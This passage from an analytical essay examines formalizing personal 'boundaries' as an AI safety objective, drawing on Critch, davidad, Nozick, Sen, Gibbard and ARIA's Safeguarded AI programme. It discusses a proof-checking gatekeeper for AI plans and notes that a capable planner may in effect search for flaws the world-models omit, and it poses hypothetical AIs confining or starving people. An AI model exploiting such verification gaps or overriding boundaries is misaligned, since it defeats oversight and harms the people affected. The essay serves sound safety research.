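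He attributes the idea to Critch and says that it would be strictly better than his own use of boundaries if it worked, but that he doesn't see how to fill in the mathematics. This is a large omission. Critch's paramecia example shows what permission looks like, but his formulas measure only how much crosses a boundary, not whether the crossing is permitted.

The surgery example shows how much a permission protocol would have to settle. Steve can't make decisions under anaesthetic, so the permission he gave beforehand must still count during the operation. It must cover removing the tumour but not taking a kidney that somebody else needs, and it must lapse if he changes his mind on the way to the operating theatre. If he arrives unconscious after a car crash, he has given no permission, but most people would still want the surgeon to operate. The AI must also take into account how it obtained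 the permission. A system that could talk Steve into anything could get his consent to anything, so the protocol is no stronger than its protection against manipulation.

Critch's idea of scoped consequentialism partly answers the question of what permission covers. A consequentialist chooses actions for their results. A scoped consequentialist also pursues a goal, but keeps both its actions and the reasoning it uses to find them within a given scope. Critch's electrician has the goal of a working thermostat, and the owner's request sets the scope.

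Unusually, the scope can limit the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Suppose an AI surgeon removing Steve's tumour could tell that he would recover faster if he lost his stressful job. It ought not to get him sacked. On Critch's account, it also shouldn't work out how to, because that isn't part of removing the tumour. He thinks it would be a mistake to merge the goal and the scope into one formula that penalises the agent for leaving its scope, since the scope constrains how the agent gets its result.

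This seems right for opportunities, since an AI that never searches for ways to manage Steve's career is unlikely to stumble on a clever one. It works less well for harms. The surgeon may kill Steve if it doesn't consider how an anaesthetic will interact with his other medicines, so its scope has to let it search widely for harms but only narrowly for opportunities. Both searches use much the same knowledge, and Critch doesn't say how to separate them.

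### Withholding a cure

Suppose Steve is dying and the AI withholds a cure. Davidad says this is "definitely not" a violation, because failing to do something beneficial isn't a counterfactual impact. Steve would be dying even if the AI didn't exist. A commenter asked whether this still held if the disease was about to violate Steve's boundary and the cure would prevent it. On davidad's definition it does, since the disease would be what violates the boundary.

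Everything here depends on what we compare the AI's behaviour with. Jonathan Richens and colleagues make the comparison explicit in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). They define the harm of an action by how much worse things turn out for somebody than they would have under a default action. In simplified form:

Harm = the average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

Here U is how well things go for the person. Because of the maximum, cases where the action helped can't cancel out cases where it hurt.

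Suppose a disease kills half of the people who have it. Pill A saves 40% of those who would have died and has no other effect, so 70% of patients survive. Pill B always cures the disease but kills 30% of patients through an unpredictable allergy, so 70% survive again. If survival scores 1, death scores 0 and the default is no treatment, pill A does no harm. With pill B, half of those who die of the allergy would have lived without treatment, so the harm is 0.15. The survival rates don't show this difference, but a boundary-based objective should account for it.

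If the AI offers no pill, it does no harm either, which agrees with davidad. But suppose the default is what a competent doctor would do, and such a doctor would prescribe pill A. Without it, the 20% of patients it would have saved die, so the harm of doing nothing is 0.2. Only the default differs between the two calculations, and Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for choosing it.

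Lakin has proposed that boundaries could supply the default, under which everyone minds their own business and any further duty comes from an agreement, such as a doctor's contract or a law that requires people to rescue those in danger. This gives sensible results for a passer-by and a doctor, but it is harder to apply to an AI on which everyone already depends. "Doing nothing" could mean that the AI never existed or that it stops work tonight, and the two are very different for a system that runs the hospitals. A designer who uses a world without the AI as the comparison also has to estimate what that world would be like, and the estimate gets less reliable every year.

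### A limit on the AI or a total to reduce

Even with an agreed definition of a violation, a designer must decide what the AI should do about other people's violations. Suppose a mob wrongly believes that Steve poisoned a well and will burn down five homes unless somebody locks him up. Robert Nozick used a similar case in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The AI has three plans.

| Plan | Violations by the AI | Violations by the mob |
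|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 |
| Warn the residents, who manage to save two homes | 0 | 3 |
| Lock Steve up | 1 | 0 |

If the AI's objective is to minimise violations by anyone, it locks Steve up. Nozick called the moral version of this a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it. He thought of rights as side constraints, which limit what each of us may do in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. An AI that treats Steve's boundary as a side constraint can't lock him up, so it warns the residents instead.

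One compromise is to penalize the AI's own violations more heavily than other people's. Suppose each violation by the mob counts as 1 and each violation by the AI counts as 10. Warning the residents gives a penalty of 3 and locking Steve up gives a penalty of 10, so Steve stays free. If the mob threatens fifteen homes and a warning still saves two, the penalty for warning rises to 13 and the AI locks him up. With any finite penalty, the AI will violate someone's boundaries when enough is at stake, and an AI that acts for billions of people will often have a lot at stake. An absolute constraint would forbid locking Steve up even if the mob were going to burn a city, which many people will find just as hard to accept. Nozick left open whether side constraints hold when the alternative is a catastrophe.

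Davidad's night watchman takes its name from Nozick's minimal state. But its utility function, quoted in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, counts violations by anyone, so it is not a side constraint on the AI's own actions. Only the worst-off citizen's score matters, so the number of people harmed makes no difference. If being locked up is slightly worse than losing a home, the AI won't lock Steve up however many homes that would save, but if it is slightly better, the AI will lock him up to save a single home. And if one person is suffering something terrible that nobody can prevent, the score stays the same whatever happens to everyone less badly off, so the AI has no reason to protect them.

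Lakin disagrees with making an AI minimise violations. A commenter on his later essay wanted AIs to respect people's boundaries and technology to strengthen them. If the houses were fireproof, for example, the AI wouldn't face its dilemma about the mob. Davidad thinks some force will be needed once powerful AIs with alien minds exist, but that the watchman AI should perhaps only defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. Taken literally, this would let the AI stand between the mob and the houses but not storm the mob's headquarters.

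Risk makes an absolute constraint difficult even when no mob is involved. Suppose an AI runs a delivery service, and each trip has a one-in-a-million chance of injuring somebody. If the constraint requires the probability of injury to be zero, the AI can't send out any vans. Davidad expects this kind of paralysis to be the most likely way for his plan to fail.

The obvious remedy is to allow small risks, but the designer must then decide what the limit applies to. A limit of one in 100,000 per trip would allow every trip that carries a one-in-a-million risk of injury. Over ten million such trips, we should expect ten injuries, and the chance of having none is about one in 22,000. A limit on the AI's activities as a whole would prevent this, but it would also forbid a national ambulance service. A limit per person seems fairer, but if it were one in a million per year, an AI serving eight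 billion people would be allowed to injure an average of 8,000 of them annually. Human societies accept risks of this sort from road traffic, along with insurance and compensation for people who are hurt. The definition of a boundary doesn't determine what the limit should be.

### Verifying plans against a specification

Davidad has also proposed using boundaries without making them a goal for any AI. People write a specification of what a plan must not do. An AI searches for plans that accomplish some limited task, and a separate checker accepts a plan only with a proof that it meets the specification. Davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023) describes the specification as the absence of a catastrophe, perhaps with a few limited constructive tasks added.

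The proposal relies on the Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis, a conjecture set out in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). It supposes that there is a set of features that people can understand and that a model of the world can calculate for any finite course of events. Each feature is a number no greater than zero, and one might be minus the extent to which Steve's boundary is violated. The hypothesis is that humanity very probably survives if all the features stay near zero, and that technology within the reach of science can keep them there.

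Lakin's *Safety first* (2024) reproduces davidad's summary of where the property he wants, Q, would lie:

All principles that humanity's CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't kill everyone

Q requires less than the whole of morality but more than bare survival. We may doubt the first arrow because Cederborg found that people who want to hurt others could influence a version of CEV, which then might not endorse respect for Steve's boundary at all. But the safety argument depends only on the second arrow. Davidad compares it to protecting your hearing, which you can do without understanding music by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. The comparison is good, but it also shows the limitation, because a volume limit doesn't change the words of a song.

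*Safety first* reports that davidad is optimistic about finding specifications that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until something better comes along. It also warns that depending on a partial solution for decades could be risky. But the 2022 plan says the coalition in charge might let the main policy run for some decades. The hypothesis is considerably easier to believe for a few weeks than for decades.

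The AI would check a plan against a set of world-models, chosen so that one of them is probably close to the truth. Suppose the specification allows at most a 1% chance of a serious violation, and three models put the chance at 0.1%, 0.2% and 2%. The checker rejects the plan, even though the average is below 1%, because a plan must pass in every model. AI systems may help find the proof that a plan passes, and a bad suggestion from one of them can slow the checker down but can't make it accept a false proof.

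Davidad would rather use a formal specification than ask people whether a plan looks good, because people judge plans inconsistently. He points out that laws have reduced bad behaviour partly by defining it more and more formally. A commenter who set out to summarise the 2022 plan listed two obvious difficulties. The first is that finding a plan that powerful may amount to building and aligning an advanced AI. The second is that anything capable of finding it will also, in effect, be searching for flaws in the theorem. The proof covers only the models, so an AI can still harm someone in a way that every model omits.

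What the features score also changes over time. In a footnote, davidad says that for a fixed period after deployment, while the AI builds planetary-scale infrastructure, they would score only the effects of its own actions, which is close to a side constraint. In the main text, which the footnote calls a simplification, they score the state of the world, whoever is responsible for it. An AI that switched from the first rule to the second could leave Steve alone during construction and lock him up afterwards.

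### Where Safeguarded AI stands

In March 2024 davidad marked the 2022 plan as largely outdated and referred readers to Safeguarded AI, the programme he was leading at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its goal was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI proposes.

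ARIA has since given up much of this. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, davidad explained why he had stopped choosing a team to develop the machine learning side. AI was improving faster than he had expected, and he now thought many of the capabilities he needed would arrive without ARIA's help. The £18 million set aside for that team went to mathematical tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the same progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, so the agency also dropped a planned funding round for uses such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity. Davidad became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

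In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The £59 million programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by having AI systems write software and control systems, along with proofs that they work. On a more recent version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to apply at any time to build security-critical software in eight-week sprints. A separate team then tries to break the software.

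There is good evidence that the method works on software. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified components, including some on a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks. But a programmer can state exactly what software must never do. For Steve, somebody would first have to work out where his boundary lies and what counts as a violation, and the revised thesis doesn't mention personal boundaries. One example it gives of a specification is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, so somebody still has to choose the default. Ammann treats the acceptable level of risk as a decision for the people affected, and the programme pays for research into how they could make it.

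### What AI developers' rules say

The companies that train the leading models write their rules in ordinary language. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and not to influence them in ways that bypass their reasoning. It also lists a few hard constraints, including one against helping anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties. These constraints restrict Claude's own actions and don't require it to stop other people from doing the same things. Anthropic has therefore chosen side constraints over minimising the total number of violations. It gives the practical reason that Claude can always obey every hard constraint at once by declining to act.

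OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, rules out using them to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Under a 2025 addition, a model working on its own should also keep to an agreed scope, which covers the subgoals it may pursue and the side effects it may cause. This resembles Critch's scoped consequentialism, although the limits apply more to what the model does than to what it thinks about.

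Neither company defines a boundary by cause and effect, and both rely on the model's judgement in cases their rules don't settle. If Steve asks for help with a risky diet, Claude can treat the decision as his. If he asks for help building a wall that will shade Carol's garden, Claude has to work out whose purview the sunlight falls under.

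## Giving everyone the same protected zone without contradiction

If Steve wants to build a high wall and Carol wants sunlight on her garden, an AI can't give both of them the final say over that light. It could choose one of them, but a group-derived AI has to follow the same rules for everyone. If Steve's protected zone includes the light around his house, Carol's must include the light around hers, so both would have the final say over the light between the houses.

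### Dividing the world into zones

To see what a zone can contain, we can describe the whole world as a list of features and assign each feature either to one person or to nobody:

World = X₁ × … × Xₙ × S

Each X is the set of ways one person's protected zone could be, so X₁ might cover every possible state of Steve's body and home. S is the set of ways the shared state could be. The multiplication signs mean that picking one option from each set gives a complete world. If the protected zones of Steve, Bob and Carol are each just a bedroom that could be white or yellow, and the shared state is just whether the monument has a roof, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible worlds. The philosopher Allan Gibbard divided the world this way in 1974 to study individual rights, and the economist Kotaro Suzumura builds on his work in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007).

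Steve has the final say over a feature if it turns out the way he chooses, whatever anybody else chooses. Two people can't both have the final say over the same feature, because their choices might conflict. If Steve chooses to leave the monument as a ruin and Carol chooses to give it a roof, none of the 16 worlds contains both choices. When no feature belongs to two zones, the AI can combine each person's choices for their own zone with any option for S, and the result is always a possible world.

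This works only if every combination of choices is physically possible. Suppose Steve and Carol both need a transplant and there is only one kidney. Each person's body is in their own zone, but they can't both choose to receive the kidney, so it has to stay in S until some rule assigns it. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) draws the same distinction with simpler examples. A man's own world can include the colour of his bathroom but not who reads the only copy of a book, because at most one person can read it.

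The same paper describes Aditi, who walks to an ice-cream shop while her mother worries about where she is. Treating the two of them as having separate worlds requires ignoring the mother's worry. An objective based on boundaries can be less strict. Aditi's walk affects her mother's thoughts only through what her mother perceives and how she responds, and a boundary allows that kind of influence.

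Everyone can have the same protected zone even if it covers different objects for each person. A rule that people decide about their own bedrooms gives each person control of a different room, and an AI can treat land the same way if each plot has one owner. The rule has to assign each thing to a single person, which it can't do for a monument that both Steve and Carol care about.

### Why a zone can't cover everything a person cares about

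Suppose n people each have the final say over whether the monument gets a roof, and each person's wish is an independent fair coin toss. They avoid a conflict only if they all want the roof or none of them do. Those are two of the 2ⁿ equally likely combinations of wishes, so the chance of no conflict is 2/2ⁿ, or 2¹⁻ⁿ.

| People with the final say | Chance of no conflict |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 50% |
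| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 30 | About 1 in 540 million |

People who grow up together often want similar things, so their wishes aren't independent like coin tosses. But everyone could have the final say only if they agreed almost perfectly. Even if each person independently had only a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting to the roof, the chance that none of eight billion people would object would be about 1 in 3,000.

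People also care about what happens in other people's lives. Bob cares a great deal about whether Steve is a heretic, so a zone that covered everything Bob cares about would include Steve's beliefs. But Steve's beliefs are inside Steve's own zone, however small we make it. So an AI couldn't give everyone a zone that covers all their concerns, even in a world without monuments.

The AI could avoid the contradiction by giving everyone a weaker power, a veto, so that the monument stays as it is unless they all agree to change it. These vetoes never conflict, but they lead to the same standstill as allowing only Pareto improvements, which suits people who already like how things are.

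### Sen's liberal paradox

John Stuart Mill wrote of a circle around every human being that no government should overstep, and zones that don't overlap seem to provide one. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, the economist Amartya Sen (1970) showed that even tiny circles can conflict with the Pareto principle, which hardly anyone had questioned. Under this principle, society shouldn't choose an outcome if everyone prefers another available one.

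Sen's best-known example involves a prude, a lewd person and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. The prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd person enjoy it. The lewd person would enjoy reading it, but would rather the prude read it and learn from it.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
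|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | z: nobody reads it | x: the prude reads it | y: the lewd person reads it |
| Lewd person | x: the prude reads it | y: the lewd person reads it | z: nobody reads it |

Suppose each of them has the final say over whether he reads the book when the alternative is that nobody does. The prude prefers z to x, so his say excludes x. The lewd person prefers y to z, so his say excludes z. That leaves y, but both prefer x to y, so the Pareto principle excludes y. Society should choose y over z, z over x, and x over y, which is a cycle.

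Sen proved that this doesn't depend on the details of the story. No method of choosing that works for every possible set of preferences can both obey the Pareto principle and give even two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each. A more intelligent AI can't get around this, because the theorem covers every method of choosing.

Suzumura points out that the paradox also remains if the rights are one-sided, so that the prude has only the right to refuse to read the book and the lewd person has only the right to insist on reading it.

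### Choosing colours in separate rooms

Gibbard's case of the bedroom walls removes a complication that we might blame for the paradox. In the book example there is only one copy, so one person's reading interferes with the other's. Suppose instead that Steve prefers white for his own room and Bob prefers yellow for his, whatever the other does. But Steve cares even more that Bob's room be white, and Bob cares even more that Steve's room be yellow.

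| Steve's room | Bob's room | Steve's ranking | Bob's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 1st | 4th |
| Yellow | White | 2nd | 2nd |
| White | Yellow | 3rd | 3rd |
| Yellow | Yellow | 4th | 1st |

If the AI leaves them alone, Steve paints his room white and Bob paints his yellow, an outcome both men rank third. Both would prefer the reverse, even though each would then sleep in a colour he dislikes. Their zones are completely separate and neither stops the other from painting anything, but their free choices still conflict with the Pareto principle. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma, in which each man does better by painting his room the colour he likes, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they swapped colours.

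In another of Gibbard's cases, the rights contradict each other even without the Pareto principle. A conformist and a nonconformist each choose a white or a blue shirt. The conformist wants to match and the nonconformist wants to differ, so the nonconformist would rather have worn the other color whenever their shirts match, and the conformist would whenever they differ. If having the final say over your shirt means never ending up in an outcome where you would rather have worn the other one, all four possible outcomes violate somebody's right.

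Suzumura attributes an exact test for this kind of contradiction to Gibbard and the economist M. J. Farrell. The test is to list every pair of outcomes over which somebody has the final say, then look for a loop that leads through these pairs from one outcome to another and back to the start, using the rights of more than one person. If there is no such loop, the rights are consistent whatever people prefer; otherwise, some set of preferences will make the rights contradict one another.

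Overlapping zones produce the shortest possible loop, with only two outcomes: Steve's right can take us from roof to ruin, and Carol's can take us back. The shirts produce a loop of four outcomes. In Sen's case, the two rights connect x to z and z to y, but not y to x, so the contradiction appears only when the Pareto principle adds that last link.

Gibbard tried giving people a right only when their preference doesn't depend on what others do. The conformist's preference depends on the other person's shirt, so he loses his right and the contradiction disappears. But Steve wants white walls whatever Bob chooses, and Bob wants yellow walls whatever Steve chooses, so both keep their rights, which still conflict with the Pareto principle.

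### Rights as permitted moves

Few people would say that anyone had violated the conformist's rights because his shirt didn't match, since he chose it himself. Nozick, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors and the economist Robert Sugden, among others, objected that Sen had misdescribed what a right is. On Nozick's account, people fix some features of the world by exercising their rights, and society then chooses only among worlds with those features.

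Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura developed the objection in 1992. In their version, neither man knows what the other will wear, and each tries to avoid the outcome he likes least. The conformist's worst outcome is to wear white while the other man wears blue, so he puts on blue. The nonconformist's worst outcome is for both to wear blue, so he puts on white. The conformist now wishes he had worn white. On Sen's definition his right to decide has failed, even though he chose freely, nobody interfered, and he regrets his choice only because he couldn't foresee the other man's.

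Sen's kind of right can also give the conformist too much power. If he had the final say over every pair of outcomes that differ only in his own shirt, the two men could never end up in different colours, because he prefers to match. The freedom to choose a shirt doesn't normally include a guarantee of matching. An AI could provide that guarantee only by letting him choose last or by controlling what the other man wears.

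Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura prefer to describe rights with a game form, an approach they credit to Gärdenfors and Sugden. A game form lists the people, the moves open to each of them, and the outcome of every combination of moves, but not anyone's preferences. Suppose Bob is giving a party. He may invite Steve or not, and Steve may accept or decline an invitation. Steve may not force Bob to invite him at gunpoint, and the rules can specify that he goes to prison if he tries.

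This approach suits Critch's aim of treating boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, because an AI can protect Steve's moves without knowing how he ranks whole worlds. A game form provides a format for davidad's boundary protocols, since it can record who may ask, who may agree and what happens after each answer. The approach also shows that the simple argument about zones works if "final say" means that Steve sets the features in his own zone. Separate zones then can't contradict one another, because every combination of settings is a possible world.

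However, the format gives little guidance on which moves to permit. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura acknowledge that a game form could equally describe a feud between two mafia families, with murder, abduction and arson as the moves. A designer who wants to protect Steve still needs to decide where Steve's zone ends and what other people may not do to it.

Some rights also require no action by the person who holds them. A Hindu who wants a Hindu cremation can't arrange it after his death, so somebody else has to do what he would have chosen. An AI in that position needs to know his preferences, just as it would with an unconscious patient. In other cases it should disregard them. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura imagine a Hindu who longs for martyrdom and would be glad if the government executed him for his religion. The government would violate his right against persecution even if it executed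 him because he wanted it to.

### What happens to the outcome that both people prefer

Treating rights as moves removes the contradiction between the shirts, but it doesn't produce a better result in Sen's case. The prude declines the book, the lewd person reads it, and neither has overstepped. The outcome is y, although both prefer x. Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura expect this conflict with the Pareto principle to persist under practically any plausible idea of individual rights.

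Philip Pettit has proposed a rival, republican account of freedom, on which you are free when nobody has arbitrary power over you. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, formalizes this account and finds it so similar to Sen's condition that a version of the paradox applies to it too. In a blog post, the philosopher Jesús Zamora Bonilla reports a 2019 proof by H. Chung that individual rights can conflict with the Pareto principle even under more sophisticated assumptions.

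This means that an AI can't have both an absolute duty to respect everybody's zone and an absolute duty to carry out every change that everyone prefers, so its designer has to decide which takes priority. Davidad's idea of limiting an AI to Pareto improvements over a world without it doesn't settle the priority. If the lewd person would read the book in a world without the AI, then making the prude read it instead counts as a Pareto improvement, since both men prefer that outcome. To stop the AI from doing so, the designer has to add the prude's right to refuse as a separate limit.

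When the Pareto principle conflicts with a person's protected zone, it seems safer to let the protected zone win. In these examples, an AI that does this sometimes leaves two people with an outcome they both like less, and they like it less largely because of their opinions about each other. An AI that puts the Pareto principle first may overrule people about their own reading and their own bedrooms whenever it calculates that they would all prefer the result, without giving them a chance to refuse if the calculation is wrong.

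### Whether a contract solves the problem

The prude and the lewd person could agree that the prude will read the book and the lewd person won't. Both prefer this to y, in which only the lewd person reads it, and either was free to refuse. If rights are permitted moves, the rules can also permit signing a contract, so the AI doesn't have to overrule anybody.

After they sign, the prude would still rather leave the book closed, so somebody has to check that he is reading it. Steve and Bob would have the same problem with their bedrooms. Once Bob has painted his room white, Steve would like to repaint his own room white too, and Bob would be just as tempted to go back to yellow. An AI that enforced their contract would need to inspect both rooms. Even if they agreed to this, the AI would be entering their homes to make sure that each was living with a colour he dislikes.

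The neighbours might manage without enforcement if each can predict how the other will respond. Suzumura studies this using Nigel Howard's theory of metagames, in which people choose policies such as "I'll keep my room yellow as long as you keep yours white". In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome both prefer becomes stable, but the worse outcome they reach when each suits himself is also stable, so good predictions don't guarantee the better result. In a version of the conformist's case, no outcome is stable for both people.

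Gibbard made contracts part of the definition of a right. On his view, people can use their rights or bargain them away, and they should give up a right when using it would set off a chain of responses that leaves them no better off. Suppose Steve's room is yellow and Bob's is white. Steve could use his right to repaint his room white, but Bob would then use his own right to paint his room yellow. Steve likes that outcome less than the original colors, so Gibbard counts his right as waived, and Bob's too. Steve's room stays yellow and Bob's stays white, which satisfies the Pareto principle.

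Suzumura calls this "rather hard to swallow", because nobody should assign people a bedroom colour they unconditionally dislike. He also proves that the solution fails under a small and seemingly sensible correction. The economist Jerry Kelly thought that people should waive a right only if using it would leave them worse off, not merely no better off. With this change, no method of choosing can satisfy the condition for every set of preferences.

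Gibbard's rule would also be dangerous if an AI applied it, because it doesn't require people to agree before they lose a right. The AI works out that Steve would do well to give up his right and then treats him as if he had. It would have to predict long chains of responses to do this, and Steve might never learn why he had lost his right. An actual contract would at least let him refuse.

Even actual contracts create a bad incentive. If Steve can get something from Bob by caring about the colour of Bob's walls, he has a reason to start caring, or to pretend to. Sen's own remedy instead limits which preferences count towards unanimity, so it depends on how much weight an AI should give to external preferences in general.

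### How large to make the zone

Given these results, the designer has to choose how large to make each zone. A small zone rarely conflicts with anyone else's but leaves out most of what Steve cares about. Enlarging it protects more of his concerns but also brings in things that other people need in their own zones.

| What the zone covers | What Steve gains | Whose zone would cover the same thing |
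|---|---|---|
| His body and thoughts | Protection from injury and from direct interference with his mind | Nobody's in most cases, though pregnancy is an exception |
| His home as well | Privacy and the colour of his walls | Anyone who lives with him |
| Light, air and quiet around the home as well | Sun in his windows and a night's sleep | His neighbours' |
| Everything he cares about | The monument, Bob's opinions and the language his grandchildren will speak | Nearly everyone's |

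People's protected zones conflict even over something as basic as a home. If Steve and Carol share a house, they can't both have the final say over the kitchen, so a home belongs to one person's zone only when that person lives alone. This trade-off underlies the prediction, in a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, that every definition of a membrane would be too narrow or too wide.

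The smallest zone also has drawbacks, because Steve's job and friends are outside it and he can lose both. To protect him from such losses, the designer has to write rules for the shared state, where Steve is one of many people with a say.

Another approach makes each person's protected zone depend on what other people mind. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), a paper on social choice, uses a condition called Liberalism. If everyone except Steve would be just as well off under one option as under another, whatever happens, society has to follow Steve's preference between them. The paper proves that Liberalism can hold together with a form of the Pareto principle if society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and meets a further condition on uncertainty.

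That does escape Sen's paradox, but it would give Steve little protection. If Bob minds what colour Steve's walls are, the two colours don't leave Bob equally well off, so the condition doesn't give Steve the final say. Among eight billion people, somebody will mind almost anything Steve does that others know about. The people Steve most needs protection from could therefore shrink his zone just by disapproving of him. Zones defined by features such as skin and walls avoid this problem because they don't depend on Bob's opinion.

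*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) discusses an impossibility theorem about aggregating preferences, and traces the difficulty to the assumption that an AI's goals should come only from people's observed preferences. It suggests also including other considerations in the aggregation. A fixed protected zone would be one such consideration, since the AI would respect it whatever the preferences added up to.

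The paper also suggests collecting information about how strongly people prefer things, which could help when zones collide. If Carol badly wants the sunlight and Steve only slightly prefers a higher wall, an AI that knew this could favour Carol. But using this information inside the zones would bring back the problem with adding up scores, where many faint preferences can outweigh Steve's strong one. An AI could use the strength of people's preferences to settle what happens in the shared state, as long as it didn't use it to make decisions about Steve's bedroom.

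Giving Steve a say over which preferences about him the AI adopts can also protect him more, without making his zone any larger. Everyone can have such a say at once, because each person's say covers only preferences about that person.

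## Settling what happens in shared spaces

An AI can respect Steve's protected zone perfectly and still let him starve, because his food grows on other people's land. His water, his wages and the roads to his house also come from outside any zone he alone could control.

### Ruining a person without touching him

A commenter on *Protecting agent boundaries*, another of Lakin's essays, pointed out that if somebody takes all the food from your local supermarkets, you die even though nobody has done anything to your boundary. Blocking out the sun could kill all of humanity in the same way. We can add two earlier cases, in which an AI encloses Steve's house in concrete or switches off the automated economy that feeds him.

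Lakin's analysis of violations helps explain why these cases are hard. He imagines somebody stabbing a cat with a sword. The stabbing can happen only if there is a sword, it collides with the cat, and the cat fails to defend itself. We can therefore protect the cat by removing swords, preventing collisions or making the cat tougher. Lakin's ideas for making people tougher include vaccines, encryption and AI assistants that filter out manipulative messages. But when a supermarket is empty, people can go hungry without anything colliding with them, and stronger defenses don't give them food.

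Lakin again answers by extending the boundary to property, but this helps less than one might hope. Emptying the shops would probably violate the farmer's boundary, but whether the concrete counts as a violation would depend on how much of the law the boundary includes.

| What the AI does | Whose property does it take or damage? | Does Steve's own property protect him? |
|---|---|---|
| Burns the farmers' crops | The farmers' | No |
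| Buys all the food at the asking price | Nobody's | No |
| Pours concrete on its own land, all around Steve's house | Nobody's | Only if the law gives him a right of way |
| Switches off automated farms that it owns | Nobody's | No |
| Shades the Earth from orbit | Nobody's, unless people own sunlight | Only if he owns some sunlight |

In the first case the AI wrongs the farmers, but it could make up for that by paying them for the crops, and Steve would still starve. Property rights also protect whoever owns the farms. If the AI owns them, switching them off is a decision about its own property.

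### Property lines come from law and custom

Extending the boundary this far also means abandoning Critch's hope that any two outsiders could find it by measuring the flow of information. Property rights depend on local law and custom, which makes them "vary wildly", as Miyazono notes in a comment on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*. In England, for example, the owner of a building whose windows have had daylight for twenty years can acquire a legal right to that light, while American courts have generally rejected that rule. Whether Steve's wall crosses Carol's boundary could therefore depend on which country they live in.

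Miyazono also sees an advantage in this, because developers could build an AI to enforce the boundaries that the law already protects in each place without first working out which ones are objectively correct. But the AI would also enforce unjust boundaries. Under a law that barred women from owning land, Carol's garden would belong to her husband. A commenter on the first of Critch's essays wanted evidence that Critch also knew when to disregard a boundary, because many boundaries are arbitrary or wrong.

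Even a good property law has to settle conflicts in which neither side is obviously the intruder. When Bob's knife cuts Steve's skin, Bob has clearly crossed Steve's boundary, but in the dispute over Steve's wall and Carol's garden, we can't tell who has crossed whose. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that such conflicts are reciprocal. Building the wall harms Carol, and forbidding it for her sake harms Steve, so somebody has to decide which use takes priority.

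Suppose the wall is worth £300 to Steve and the sunlight is worth £500 to Carol. If Carol has a right to the light, Steve can't offer her enough to give it up, so there is no wall. If Steve has a right to build, Carol can pay him £400 not to, so there is still no wall. When people can bargain easily, the space is used the same way whoever has the right, but Carol is £400 poorer in the second case. If Steve has the right and Carol has only £100, she can't pay him enough, and he builds the wall.

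*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, describes harms to third parties as "just bargaining failures". This is a useful way to think about harm between two neighbours, but it is less useful for air pollution, since nobody could negotiate with everyone who breathes the air.

Davidad and Lakin would have designers specify some things separately, including clean air and water. Davidad calls these "constructive goals" and includes food among them. These goals would stop an AI from emptying the supermarkets or switching off the farms. An AI can obey a ban on violations by doing nothing, but it can't meet these goals that way, because supplying water takes water. If three people need 40 litres each and only 100 litres are available, the AI needs a rule for dividing the shortage. A guaranteed minimum also doesn't determine what the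 AI should do about everything above that minimum, such as Steve's wall or the monument.

### Bargaining from a safe home

For shared matters, Critch proposes bargaining, with each person's protected boundary as the disagreement point. He suggests looking first for a physical boundary strong enough to protect each party, and if there isn't one, for a social convention that does, such as a norm against attacking people at home. If neither exists, he suggests asking whether the parties would have agreed to respect one another's boundaries behind a veil of ignorance, before knowing which of them they would turn out to be.

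We can see what the fallback does by working through an example. Ann and Ben can reopen an old well if they agree on how to share it. The well is worth 10 units in total. If they don't agree, each goes home and gets by on rainwater, which is worth 2 units. The best-known solution, from the mathematician John Nash, is the division that makes the product of the two people's gains over their fallbacks as large as possible. If Ann gets x and the fallbacks are a for Ann and b for Ben, that product is

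(x − a) × (10 − x − b)

The two gains always add up to 10 − a − b. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is largest when they are equal, so Ann and Ben gain the same amount. This gives

Ann's share = (10 + a − b) / 2

With fallbacks of 2 and 2, Ann and Ben each get 5. If nothing protects Ben's home, Ann can threaten to wreck it unless he accepts her terms. Wrecking it would take her a little effort, so her fallback drops to 1, while his drops to −5. Ann's share then rises to 8 and Ben's falls to 2.

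| Situation | Ann's fallback | Ben's fallback | Ann gets | Ben gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both homes are safe | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Ann can wreck Ben's home | 1 | −5 | 8 | 2 |
| Both homes are safe, but Ann has a spring in her garden | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

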